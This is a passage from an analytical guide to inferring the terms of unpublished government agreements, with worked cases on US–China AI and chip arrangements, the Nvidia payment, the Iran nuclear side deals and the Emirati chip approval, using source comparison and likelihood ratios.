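Publication got worse after the audit period. When the legal news site Lawfare sued in March 2026, the State Department had not posted the text of any binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. Anderson, a Lawfare editor and former State Department lawyer, suspects that staff cuts in July 2025 were partly responsible, and does not doubt the good faith of the officials who remain. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed Lawfare to pursue its claims about particular missing agreements, of which its complaint named at least nine. He dismissed its broader challenge to the department's general conduct (LAW.co,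 *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, 2026). By late September the department had published information on legal authority for agreements up to July 2026, so it had at least partly caught up.

### The Nvidia payment: an announcement without a text

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In August Trump announced that sales to China could resume and that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15% of the revenue from certain chips sold there.

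Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned in a statement that any request for the money might lead to litigation and raise its costs, according to Capital Brief (2025).

The evidence now suggests that there was less of an agreement than Trump had announced, though a suspicious reader might have concluded that the real terms were in a secret contract. Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, testified to members of two House committees on 2 December 2026 that he had told the administration Nvidia would not pay. He said he had found no legal basis for the charge: "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". The quotation comes from News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20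 sales* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster MS NOW.

Teter has an interest in how the story looks, but he was under oath, and his account fits what Nvidia told investors in 2025. It does not establish whether Nvidia ever paid anything or what AMD did.

In January 2026 the administration put a similar charge into legal form by imposing a 25% tariff on chips that companies import from Taiwan and re-export to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Huang had proposed 15%, and Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The tariff was public, but Huang's account of the bargaining came out only through a congressional interview.

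### The testing framework: a text that officials are withholding

The US government has a written framework for testing AI models before release, but will not publish it. The framework is a voluntary arrangement with AI companies, so the rules on international agreements do not cover it. In early August 2026 the White House said it had finished the framework, but it would not reveal the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

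Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages.

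An agency that withholds records in such a lawsuit normally has to list them and give its legal grounds. The list here includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government invoked the exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents. So outsiders know the framework's title, date and length, but not its terms. A records request can be worth making even if the agency refuses it, because the refusal may show whether a text exists.

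### Where to look, and in what order

The best places to look first are those where the law requires publication, followed by those where a text or its terms may appear for other reasons.

1. Treaty registers come first. The UN Treaty Collection and the organisation that keeps the original, such as the Council of Europe, should have any binding treaty. For American agreements, the State Department posts binding texts in its Treaties and Other International Acts Series and non-binding ones in monthly zip files on a separate page. The legal authority for each group is on two further pages. GAO found no way to search all four at once, so a reader has to check each of them.

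2. Congressional filings include the department's reports under the Case-Zablocki Act, committee letters and transcripts. The House China committee has posted Teter's full interview with Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Committees can also release records that an agency keeps confidential. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing files showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese companies.

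3. The other party's official gazette may have a text that the first party has not published. Chinese law requires the legislature's standing committee to publish the treaties it ratifies in its gazette, and the foreign ministry compiles a treaty collection. These rules cover treaties and similar agreements, not political understandings, for which a reader usually has only statements from the foreign ministry or Xinhua.

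4. Regulators' decisions matter most for chips. The Commerce Department publishes its general export rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but not individual licences. Published decisions can also be incomplete: Nvidia accepted non-public conditions from China's regulator, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Agreed to Non-Public Conditions With China to Secure Key Technology* (2026).

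5. Securities filings are useful when an agreement affects a listed company, because the company must tell investors about important risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. Nvidia's disclosures in August 2025 gave a more accurate picture of the 15% charge than the president's announcement did. But a company need not disclose a term that makes little difference to its business.

If all of these fail, a records request remains possible. It can take months.

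### What a missing text shows

GAO's figures suggest that a missing text is only weak evidence of deliberate withholding. GAO estimated that 62% of the binding agreements the United States had to publish were not on the website after 120 days. A text that officials were deliberately holding back would certainly be missing at that point. If all the delays in the audit were innocent, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.62, or about 1.6, which would raise a 5% suspicion of deliberate withholding to only about 8%.

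Only 22% of non-binding arrangements were missing at the deadline, so the ratio is about 4.5 and the same suspicion rises to 19%. Both ratios would have been closer to 1 in the second half of 2025, when the State Department was posting very little.

The calculation assumes that a text exists. If officials may not have written anything down, as with the Nvidia payment, a missing text also makes it more likely that the announced agreement was vague or unfinished. Even officials who deliberately withhold a text may have described its terms honestly.

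The US–China incident channel is so new that the lack of a published text is only weak evidence that something is being hidden. If the channel began operating on 25 September 2026, when the White House released its fact sheet, and if it falls under the Act, the State Department has until about 23 January 2027 to publish any text. The evidence would be stronger if, by spring 2027, the department had published its other arrangements from autumn 2026 but not this one. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee could ask for the text now.

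## Comparing the official accounts with each other

When there is no text to read, the next best evidence is usually the other side's account. American and Chinese officials write for different audiences, so one government often publishes what the other leaves out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing in May left out both tariffs and the AI talks that Beijing announced. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, an NPR comparison of the two accounts, reported that Chinese officials said the two sides would discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of goods. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that the White House announced the AI dialogue in September, along with better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Someone who read only the American account in May would have missed both subjects, though neither was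 secret.

### How to set out the comparison

1. Collect each government's account of the same meeting and break it into single claims. If an official says that China will buy 200 aircraft in return for a supply of engines, that makes three claims: the purchase, the supply, and the exchange of one for the other.

2. Mark each claim as confirmed by both governments, asserted by one, or contradicted. Two accounts contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. If one government makes a claim and the other is silent, the claim is merely one-sided.

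3. Write down who made the claim, in what form and when. Several offices usually check a fact sheet before it goes out, whereas an interview answer depends on one official's memory and choice of words. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying, which encourages truthful answers but also narrow ones.

4. Ask what each government gains by including the claim or leaving it out. A claim counts for more when it is awkward for the government that makes it.

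### What confirmation and omission are worth

A claim that both governments make is strong evidence, because rivals rarely help each other mislead. Suppose that when two governments agree on a term, both announce it in 40% of cases. When they haven't agreed on it, both would announce it only if one invented or misunderstood the term and the other went along, perhaps in 1% of cases. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so a joint announcement raises the probability that the term was agreed from 50% to about 98%.

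A claim that only one government makes might appear in 30% of cases where the term is real and, because officials exaggerate and misunderstand each other, in 10% of cases where it isn't. The claim is then three times as likely if the term is real, which raises a 50% probability that the term is real to only 75%. These percentages are guesses, but under most plausible alternatives, confirmation by another government would still be much stronger evidence.

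Rival governments sometimes share an interest in a misleading account. In 1962 both the American and Soviet governments left the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey out of their accounts of the Cuban settlement, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. When both governments make the same claim, their agreement supports that claim but is little help in finding what both have left out. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the claim flatters both leaders, such as a claim that their talks were constructive.

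An omission by one government is weak evidence of a secret because officials leave things out for many ordinary reasons. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they released a short statement that did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, according to Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026). The wars were already public knowledge, and leaders often leave out whatever they cannot agree on.

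Suppose a government leaves a sensitive subject out of its account in 90% of the cases where it has made a secret bargain on that subject, and in 60% of the cases where it has not. An omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability of a secret bargain from 5% to about 7%. An omission is stronger evidence when the government had a good reason to include the subject and had included similar things before.

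### Beijing, May 2026

The table compares the White House fact sheet of 17 May with what Chinese officials announced. Most of the Chinese entries come from two other comparisons, one by NPR and one by The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy (*Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards of trade and investment | The leaders created both | The leaders created both | Confirmed by both |
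| Boeing aircraft | China approved an initial purchase of 200 | China will buy 200, and the US will guarantee engines and parts | Purchase confirmed by both; engine guarantee asserted by China |
| Farm goods | China will buy at least $17 billion a year through 2028 | Better access for American goods, with no amount; the US will admit more Chinese dairy, aquatic products and bonsai | Amount asserted by the US; American concessions asserted by China |
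| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages | Absent from the summit readouts | Asserted by the US |
| Iran | The leaders agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon | The leaders discussed the Middle East | Agreement asserted by the US |
| North Korea | The leaders share the goal of removing its nuclear weapons | Absent | Asserted by the US |
| Taiwan | Absent | Xi called it the most important issue between the countries | Discussion asserted by China; neither side announced an agreement |
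| Tariffs | Absent | The two sides will discuss cuts on at least $30 billion of goods | Asserted by China |
| AI | Absent | The two governments will hold talks | Asserted by China |

The American and Chinese accounts don't contradict each other in any row of the table. Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, told NPR that the inconsistencies were minor, and that Trump wanted to appear as a master negotiator and Xi as an equal partner. Those aims explain much of the difference between the accounts. The White House listed Chinese purchases, while Beijing paired the aircraft and farm goods with American concessions.

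Wildau also suggested that China did not confirm the $17 billion because its officials probably prefer to be seen buying what the country needs, not promising an arbitrary sum. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) noted that China's Commerce Ministry described the trade results as preliminary. The amount may therefore have been less settled than the fact sheet implied.

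China's omission of rare earths looks more significant, because Washington wanted supplies of these metals most. But a term that one party has published is no longer secret, even if the other omits it. The Asia Group suggested that Beijing wanted to keep its freedom over how to carry out the commitment and its leverage for later talks. About a week after the summit, NPR also reported China's position that the export controls were lawful and that officials reviewed applications for civilian use that met the rules. Both governments may have been describing the same thing. China could address American concerns by approving more civilian applications, which Washington would call a concession and Beijing would call existing policy. Later statements, and those of other ministries, are therefore worth checking before marking a subject as omitted.

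The White House's omission of Taiwan raised a more serious suspicion, that Trump might have privately promised Xi to hold back weapons from the island. After the summit Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". In September a White House review was still holding up a sale worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank.

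The White House's omission of Taiwan is weak evidence of a promise, since a White House that had promised nothing would also have wanted to keep Taiwan out of a list of farm and aircraft sales. China's account is evidence against a promise. Xi put Taiwan at the centre of the meeting, yet Chinese officials did not claim that he had won a concession on it, although that would have been their greatest success of the summit. They could have stayed quiet at Trump's request, as Khrushchev did for Kennedy. The delayed arms sale to Taiwan is better evidence of a promise than the omission, but a president reviewing his options would delay it too. If Trump still regarded the arms sales as a bargaining chip after the summit, he had probably not yet traded them.

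Both sides can confirm a phrase without agreeing on what it means. The US and Chinese governments both said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu found that in Washington the phrase often means reducing risk between rival powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also linked it to respect for China's "core interests" and to keeping competition within "proper limits". If Trump approved the arms sale, Beijing could accuse him of breaking the understanding and Washington could deny that it had ever covered Taiwan, without either side misquoting the agreed words. The phrase and its meaning should therefore have separate rows in the comparison, with only the phrase marked as confirmed.

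### Washington, September 2026

The first accounts of the September summit were a poor guide to its results on AI. Trump told reporters on 25 September that the two sides had "made great strides". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said around that time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kelly and colleagues saw no formal AI agreement on 25 September, although they knew that American officials had announced plans, before the leaders met, for an incident line.

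The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on this summit came out at 11:29 that night, Washington time. The incident channel it describes is compatible with Trump's reluctance about guardrails, because a way to send warnings is not a guardrail.

Beijing did not comment immediately, so for several hours only one side had reported the channel. Xinhua confirmed it about six hours after the fact sheet came out, if the time on its report is Beijing time. A reader who assessed the claim that night and never checked again would have trusted it too little.

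China's cabinet, the State Council, also published a text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
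| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The two versions are therefore closer to copies of one short agreed text than to independent sources. China's copy is valuable because it shows that Beijing was willing to endorse that text.

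Both versions refer to the "next" exchange of a dialogue that the summit had just created. Officials were probably counting talks they had held a few days earlier, during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, describes those talks. The difference between "by" and "in" would have mattered only if the two sides had met in October.

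The September accounts come closest to contradicting each other over what to call the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", as both Berkowitz and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The next day the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own version, though changing that one term would have confirmed the American claim. Xinhua used "AI" again in November. Chinese officials may have agreed only that the Americans could use their preferred term in the American text, or the White House may have mistaken a polite lack of objection for consent. The difference is small, but it suggests that when American officials say the Chinese "agreed" to something, they may sometimes mean that nobody on the Chinese side refused.

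The two texts probably cover the same incidents, because the White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Outside the Trump administration, the word usually means AI far more capable than people. Under that meaning, the channel would not cover ordinary failures of today's models.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

There are three accounts of what Trump and Xi said about AI on 19 November, and they differ more than the September texts do.

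The Chinese readout, which Xinhua published that day, includes Xi's call for human control of AI in a list of things he said. It does not present the call as an agreement, and it does not mention military use. The readout does use the word "agreed" where it reports an agreement, as when the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship.

Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline describes this as an agreement, which is more than the quoted remarks support.

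His exact words are also uncertain. Ng quotes Trump's opening remarks about a "very lopsided relationship" and China's "insatiable appetite", while BigGo Finance has "very unbalanced" and "limitless demand" in the same places. BigGo Finance also converts dollar amounts into yen, so its article was probably translated from Japanese, with the quotations put into Japanese and then back into English. Any argument that depends on the word "minimum" would need to be checked against the original interview.

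Bessent worded the commitment in three different ways in a CNBC interview a day later, which AsiaOne quotes at some length. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. If a commander ordered an attack and an AI system then chose the targets alone, that would break the first version of the commitment but perhaps not the last.

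The Chinese statement therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's claim. China had, however, published an understanding about AI and weapons before. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts in much the same words. In Shenzhen, Xi was already talking about human control. If he had agreed to what Bessent described, Chinese officials could easily have added it.

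Suppose Bessent's statement alone would make it 80% likely that the leaders agreed to what he described. If they did, there might have been a 60% chance of the agreement appearing in the Chinese readout. If they had only exchanged general remarks, the chance would have been perhaps 5%. Its omission from the readout therefore has a likelihood ratio of 40/95, or about 0.42, which lowers the probability that they agreed from 80% to 63%.

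The 60% chance of publication may be too high. A promise about nuclear weapons requires China to give up little, because its leaders would be unlikely to let a machine decide to launch them anyway. A promise about all military decisions could restrict drones and other weapons that its armed forces want to develop, so Beijing would have more reason not to publish it. If the chance of publication was only 30%, the probability falls to about 75%.

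Most plausibly, Xi made his usual point about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the conversation in military terms. Bessent had told an American audience on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, so he went to Shenzhen with something like this in mind. If so, the leaders did discuss the subject but made no defined commitment, and the American account is somewhat too strong. This differs from the usual suspicion that officials reveal less than they agreed to.

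On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the AI dialogue due that month as a future event, and neither government appears to have announced a session by 5 December. By comparison, Ng reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the US–China Board of Trade, which the May summit created, had first met by video on 13 November. The ministry took only six days to announce a routine trade meeting. Officials might be slower to announce a meeting on AI, or they might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but more probably the session has been delayed.

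The Board of Trade also shows that official accounts that seem to conflict may be compatible. In September the White House said that the board had begun operating that week, according to CBS News. The Chinese ministry called the November meeting the board's first. Staff could have started work before the board's members met.

### One government in June and July 2025

The same method works for comparing what one government's officials say at different times. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Kessler had approved any controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said that "when we impose controls", the decision is based on an assessment of national security and foreign policy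 interests.

In July the administration let Nvidia resume the H20 sales to China that it had stopped in April. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary and Kessler's superior, said the decision was part of the negotiations over Chinese rare earths. Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", which China makes from those metals. Bessent said of the H20 controls that "you might say that that was a negotiating chip" in the trade talks in Geneva and London.

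Meeks and another senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, quoted all of this in a letter to Lutnick and argued that the July remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). There are several ways to reconcile the remarks with the testimony.

Kessler and Lutnick could both have been telling the truth, because Kessler was talking about imposing controls and Lutnick was explaining why the administration had lifted one. The department could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April, and negotiators could have offered to remove the restriction later. The administration would still have had to explain why a chip too dangerous to sell in April was safe to sell in July. Bessent's answer was that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent.

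Kessler may also not have known what the negotiators were doing. The Geneva talks were in May, and the London talks ended on 10 June, two days before he testified. By Bessent's account, the controls were already part of the negotiations by then. Kessler could have truthfully said what he had approved and why without knowing what Bessent was negotiating.

Kessler's answer was also broad. The export control law that the letter quotes allows the government to restrict exports to further American foreign policy. An official who saw a steady supply of rare earths as a foreign policy interest could give the same explanation and still have wanted leverage.

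The July remarks may have been the inaccurate ones. The letter cites a New York Times report that Trump decided to lift the controls by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Lutnick and Bessent may have preferred to describe a favour to a company as a clever trade with China. Bessent's phrase "you might say" would fit an explanation that someone came up with afterwards.

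Finally, Kessler may have misled the committee, either with a false denial or with a careful answer that was true only in a narrow sense, as Bundy said of the denials about Turkey.

The distinction between imposing controls and lifting them needs the fewest assumptions and fits every quoted remark, so I would not treat the July statements as strong evidence that Kessler lied. They are better evidence that the administration linked chips to rare earths. Two cabinet members said so, even though it invited the awkward charge that they were trading away security. But they belonged to the same administration and may have been repeating the same line, so they are not independent sources. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi were political opponents and quoted only part of Kessler's answer. The recording of the hearing could settle whether he misled the committee, because it would show whether he also denied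 that the administration would lift a control in exchange for a trade concession.

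## Weighing press reports and leaks

When governments leave a term out of their accounts, the first public evidence of it usually comes from a reporter, a think tank or an unnamed official. Such reports are often right about a fact and wrong about its importance. Six checks, applied in the order below, help to separate the fact from the claims about its importance.

1. Trace the report to its origin. Follow phrases such as "according to" from one story to the next until they lead to someone who saw a document or took part in the events.

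2. Count independent sources, not outlets. If one report triples the odds of a hidden term, three reporters who each discovered it separately would raise a 20% suspicion to 87%. Newspapers that merely repeat the first report add nothing to it.

3. Ask what the source could have known and what they gain. An official who attended the talks may know the terms, while a colleague in another ministry may have heard only a summary. Opponents of an agreement have reason to leak its worst clause, and supporters have reason to offer reassurance. Neither motive makes a leak false, but it affects what the source leaves out.

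4. Separate a document from someone's description of it. Readers can compare a published text with the story a reporter built on it. If they have only the description, they cannot tell what the reporter skipped or misread.

5. Read a denial for exactly what it denies. Put it next to the original claim and look for any word that narrows it.

6. Look for corrections. News agencies often replace a story with a new version without explaining the change, while other outlets go on quoting the old one.

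The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a good case to practise on, because some of its confidential papers later became public.

### Iran's arrangements with the inspectors

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, announced a "Road-map" for settling old questions about whether Iran had worked on a bomb. USIP, an American peace research institute, has reproduced the Road-map's public text, which mentions separate arrangements, including one on Parchin, a military site near Tehran. The IAEA kept the contents of those arrangements confidential.

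A week later two Republican members of Congress, Tom Cotton and Mike Pompeo, announced that IAEA officials had told them of two side deals that would stay secret. The label "side deal" mattered because a recent American law required the administration to give Congress any side agreements. Stoil reports in *‘Side deals’ cast shadow over Congress Iran review* that the State Department's spokesman, John Kirby, replied that there were no side deals or secret deals "that the P5+1 has not been briefed on in detail". This wording left open that there were side deals the P5+1, the six powers, did know about. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed the same day that the arrangements existed.

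Cotton and Pompeo had also said that the IAEA would not share the texts with other nations. That claim was too strong, at least in practice. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the American negotiator Wendy Sherman soon confirmed that she had seen them.

### Who took the samples at Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building at Parchin, and wanted to look for traces. On 19 August 2015 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iranian technicians would take the samples themselves. Its reporter had seen a draft of the arrangement, and one unnamed official said it did not differ substantially from the final version. The AP then published the whole draft, which its reporter had been able to copy out but not keep. Two unnamed officials told the AP that the draft matched the final agreement.

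The draft is less than a page long. Under it, Iran would give the IAEA photographs, videos and samples from inside one building and from two points outside the complex. The work would use Iranian equipment and the IAEA's containers and seals, and the IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of the activities. Afterwards the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, and his deputy would visit as guests of the Iranian government.

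AP's story claimed more than this text supported. One version described the IAEA as "barred from physically visiting the site", although the draft provided for a visit by the agency's two most relevant officials and did not specify where inspectors would be during the sampling. Republicans in Congress went further still, with Senator Lindsey Graham saying the arrangement was like "allowing the inmates to run the jail".

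Amano responded the next day in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), saying he was disturbed by suggestions that the IAEA had "given responsibility for nuclear inspections to Iran". He did not deny AP's most specific claim, that Iranians would take the samples. He said he had a legal duty to keep the terms confidential, which may explain his silence on that point, but readers had no reason to treat his statement as a denial of it.

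According to the Washington Examiner, AP cut the passages about sampling from its story, restored them in another article and then cut them again, without an editor's note. A spokesman said that editors had only needed the space. The changes made the story harder to judge, because readers could have mistaken the cuts for a retraction and dismissed the part that later proved correct.

Some experts also doubted the draft. In *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong*, Rofer (2015) argued that the draft might be a very early version, because it lacked the detailed sampling plan such an agreement needs. Rofer, who had managed environmental work at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, also explained why it need not matter who takes the samples. Inspectors could seal the cameras, follow the technicians by video and satellite positioning, and require a toy they had bought that day to appear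 in every photograph.

Rauf (2016), a former IAEA official, made a similar case in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*. Samplers wipe surfaces at the site with squares of cloth, and laboratories can then detect a few billionths of a gram of nuclear material. But Rauf assumed that inspectors would be present and watching.

In September two Western diplomats assured Reuters that inspectors would be physically present. On 21 September the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency said, also according to Reuters, that Iranian experts had taken the samples without them. Iran had a motive to say this, because it wanted to appear to have kept foreigners out of a military base. But Amano, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, confirmed that Iranians had taken the samples and said that the IAEA had monitored the process, without claiming that inspectors were in the room.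 Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, reported that the monitoring was done with cameras and GPS. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work without being physically present, which matches the leaked draft.

The leak that damaged the agreement was right about the sampling, while the leak defending it was wrong about the inspectors. The two diplomats gave the same reassurance, but they may have heard it at the same briefing.

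The claim that Iran had inspected itself was still an exaggeration. Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, said that Iranians had taken part in only one of the 12 elements of the process. That count makes the IAEA look better than it should, because the swiping is one of the easiest elements to cheat on and several of the others are paperwork or laboratory work.

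The results are better evidence that the monitoring worked. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that the samples contained none of the explosive compounds that long-term storage would have left. If the Iranian technicians had been free to choose which dust to hand over, they could have picked some that fitted their government's account.

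The argument over who took the samples drew attention away from a larger problem that had been publicly visible for years. Commercial satellite images showed that since February 2012 Iran had refurbished the building, demolished others nearby and scraped the ground around them. The IAEA concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

### The exemptions of 2016

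The nuclear agreement (JCPOA) set up a Joint Commission, in which the parties dealt with problems in carrying it out. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 1 September 2016) reported that before 16 January 2016, the day the main sanctions relief began, the commission had secretly exempted some Iranian materials and equipment from the agreement's limits.

By their account, uranium in certain kinds of waste did not count towards Iran's limit of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran could keep 19 hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) larger than the agreement normally allowed. It could also store surplus heavy water, which some reactors use, in Oman without first finding a buyer. One official told them that without the exemptions, some Iranian facilities would have broken the agreement's limits on the day sanctions relief began.

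All of this rested on officials whom Albright and Stricker did not name, and Reuters' *'US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran'* (2016) noted that the news agency could not verify it. But the officials' governments had taken part in the negotiations, so they could have known. They also gave details that a document might later disprove, such as the number and locations of hot cells, which is a risk for someone who is guessing or inventing. They may also have had a motive, since the commission was considering further exemptions and publicity might have discouraged the commission from granting them.

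The US government attacked the report but did not contradict most of it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*, the White House accused critics of "misinformation and distortions", and an official said that Iran had never exceeded 300 kilograms. The official also rejected the word "secret" because the published agreement described the commission and the administration had briefed Congress.

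Kirby's press briefing that day, transcribed by the State Department (2016), is useful practice in reading denials. He said that the commission had granted no "exceptions" that would let Iran keep excess material "that it could use in a breakout scenario", meaning a rush to build a bomb. When reporters asked several times whether it had granted any "exemptions", he answered that the commission's work was confidential and that he was not privy to it. Confidentiality alone cannot explain that answer, because he had been willing to discuss exceptions.

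He also described the limit as 300 kilograms of "usable" uranium. One reporter read the clause aloud and pointed out that it did not contain that word. Anyone with the public agreement could have checked this.

Albright and Stricker's later paper, *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, explains the odd choice of noun. It says they asked government officials which word to use, and the officials told them categorically to write "exemptions" and not "exceptions". If so, Kirby's denial was true in the same narrow sense as the American denials about missiles in Turkey.

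On 23 December the IAEA published eight papers from the JCPOA Joint Commission under the title *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). One of them, *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) on hot cells, approves 19 cells, in groups of two, three, six and eight. Based on the dimensions it gives, their volumes range from about 9 to about 47 cubic metres, against a normal limit of 6. A separate *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) from the same day covers heavy water. The commission had also declared some uranium in waste "unrecoverable" and left it out of the 300-kilogram limit, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016).

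| Claim in September 2016 | What the papers show | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Iran could keep 19 oversized hot cells | The commission approved 19, for stated civilian uses and subject to IAEA verification | Correct, but the public agreement let the commission approve larger cells |
| Some uranium in waste did not count towards the limit | The commission excluded "unrecoverable" uranium | Correct |
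| Iran could hold surplus heavy water abroad without a buyer | The surplus had to leave Iran and stay abroad under IAEA verification until sold | Correct; the decision does not mention Oman |
| Without the exemptions, Iran would have broken the limits | The hot cells needed approval; for uranium, the answer depends on the amount in the waste | Correct for hot cells, uncertain for uranium |
| The decisions were secret | The commission had not published them, but the agreement said its work would be confidential | Correct for the public, overstated for Congress |
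| Iran was systematically weakening the agreement | The papers show several concessions, with conditions | Not established |

The White House's statement that Iran had never exceeded 300 kilograms was therefore true only by the commission's method of counting, which the public had not seen. Reuters exaggerated in the other direction by writing in its opening sentence that the powers had let Iran "evade" restrictions, which makes a joint decision by all the parties sound like cheating.

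The dispute over how to describe the papers continued after their release. The European Union's covering letter described them as "merely providing clarifications" (quoted in VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*). Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, counted four papers that granted Iran concessions beyond the agreement's text. They accepted that the concessions might be minor and justifiable, but asked why the parties had then left them out of the agreement. Both descriptions can be accurate, because clarifying what counts as uranium also changes how much of it Iran may keep.

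Albright and Stricker had warned that the commission might next exempt uranium left in the equipment of a plant that made uranium powder. In January 2017 the commission excluded the part it judged unrecoverable, in another *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) that became public. But Bauer and Clawson noted that the commission had made many other decisions it had not released. The December papers could confirm much of the leak, but they could not show that it was complete.

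### The Emirati investment and the AI chips

The same checks apply to a more recent case whose private papers have not been published. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips. On 31 January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, shortly before Trump took office, a senior Emirati royal had secretly backed the purchase of almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

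The royal was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to The Jerusalem Post, he had tried to get the chips before, and the Biden administration had turned him down. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, Tahnoon's representatives signed a contract with Eric Trump, the president's son, to buy 49% of the company for $500 million.

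The first instalment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). At least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Tahnoon visited the White House in March and expressed interest in cooperating on AI, and the chip approval followed in May, according to Polskie Radio.

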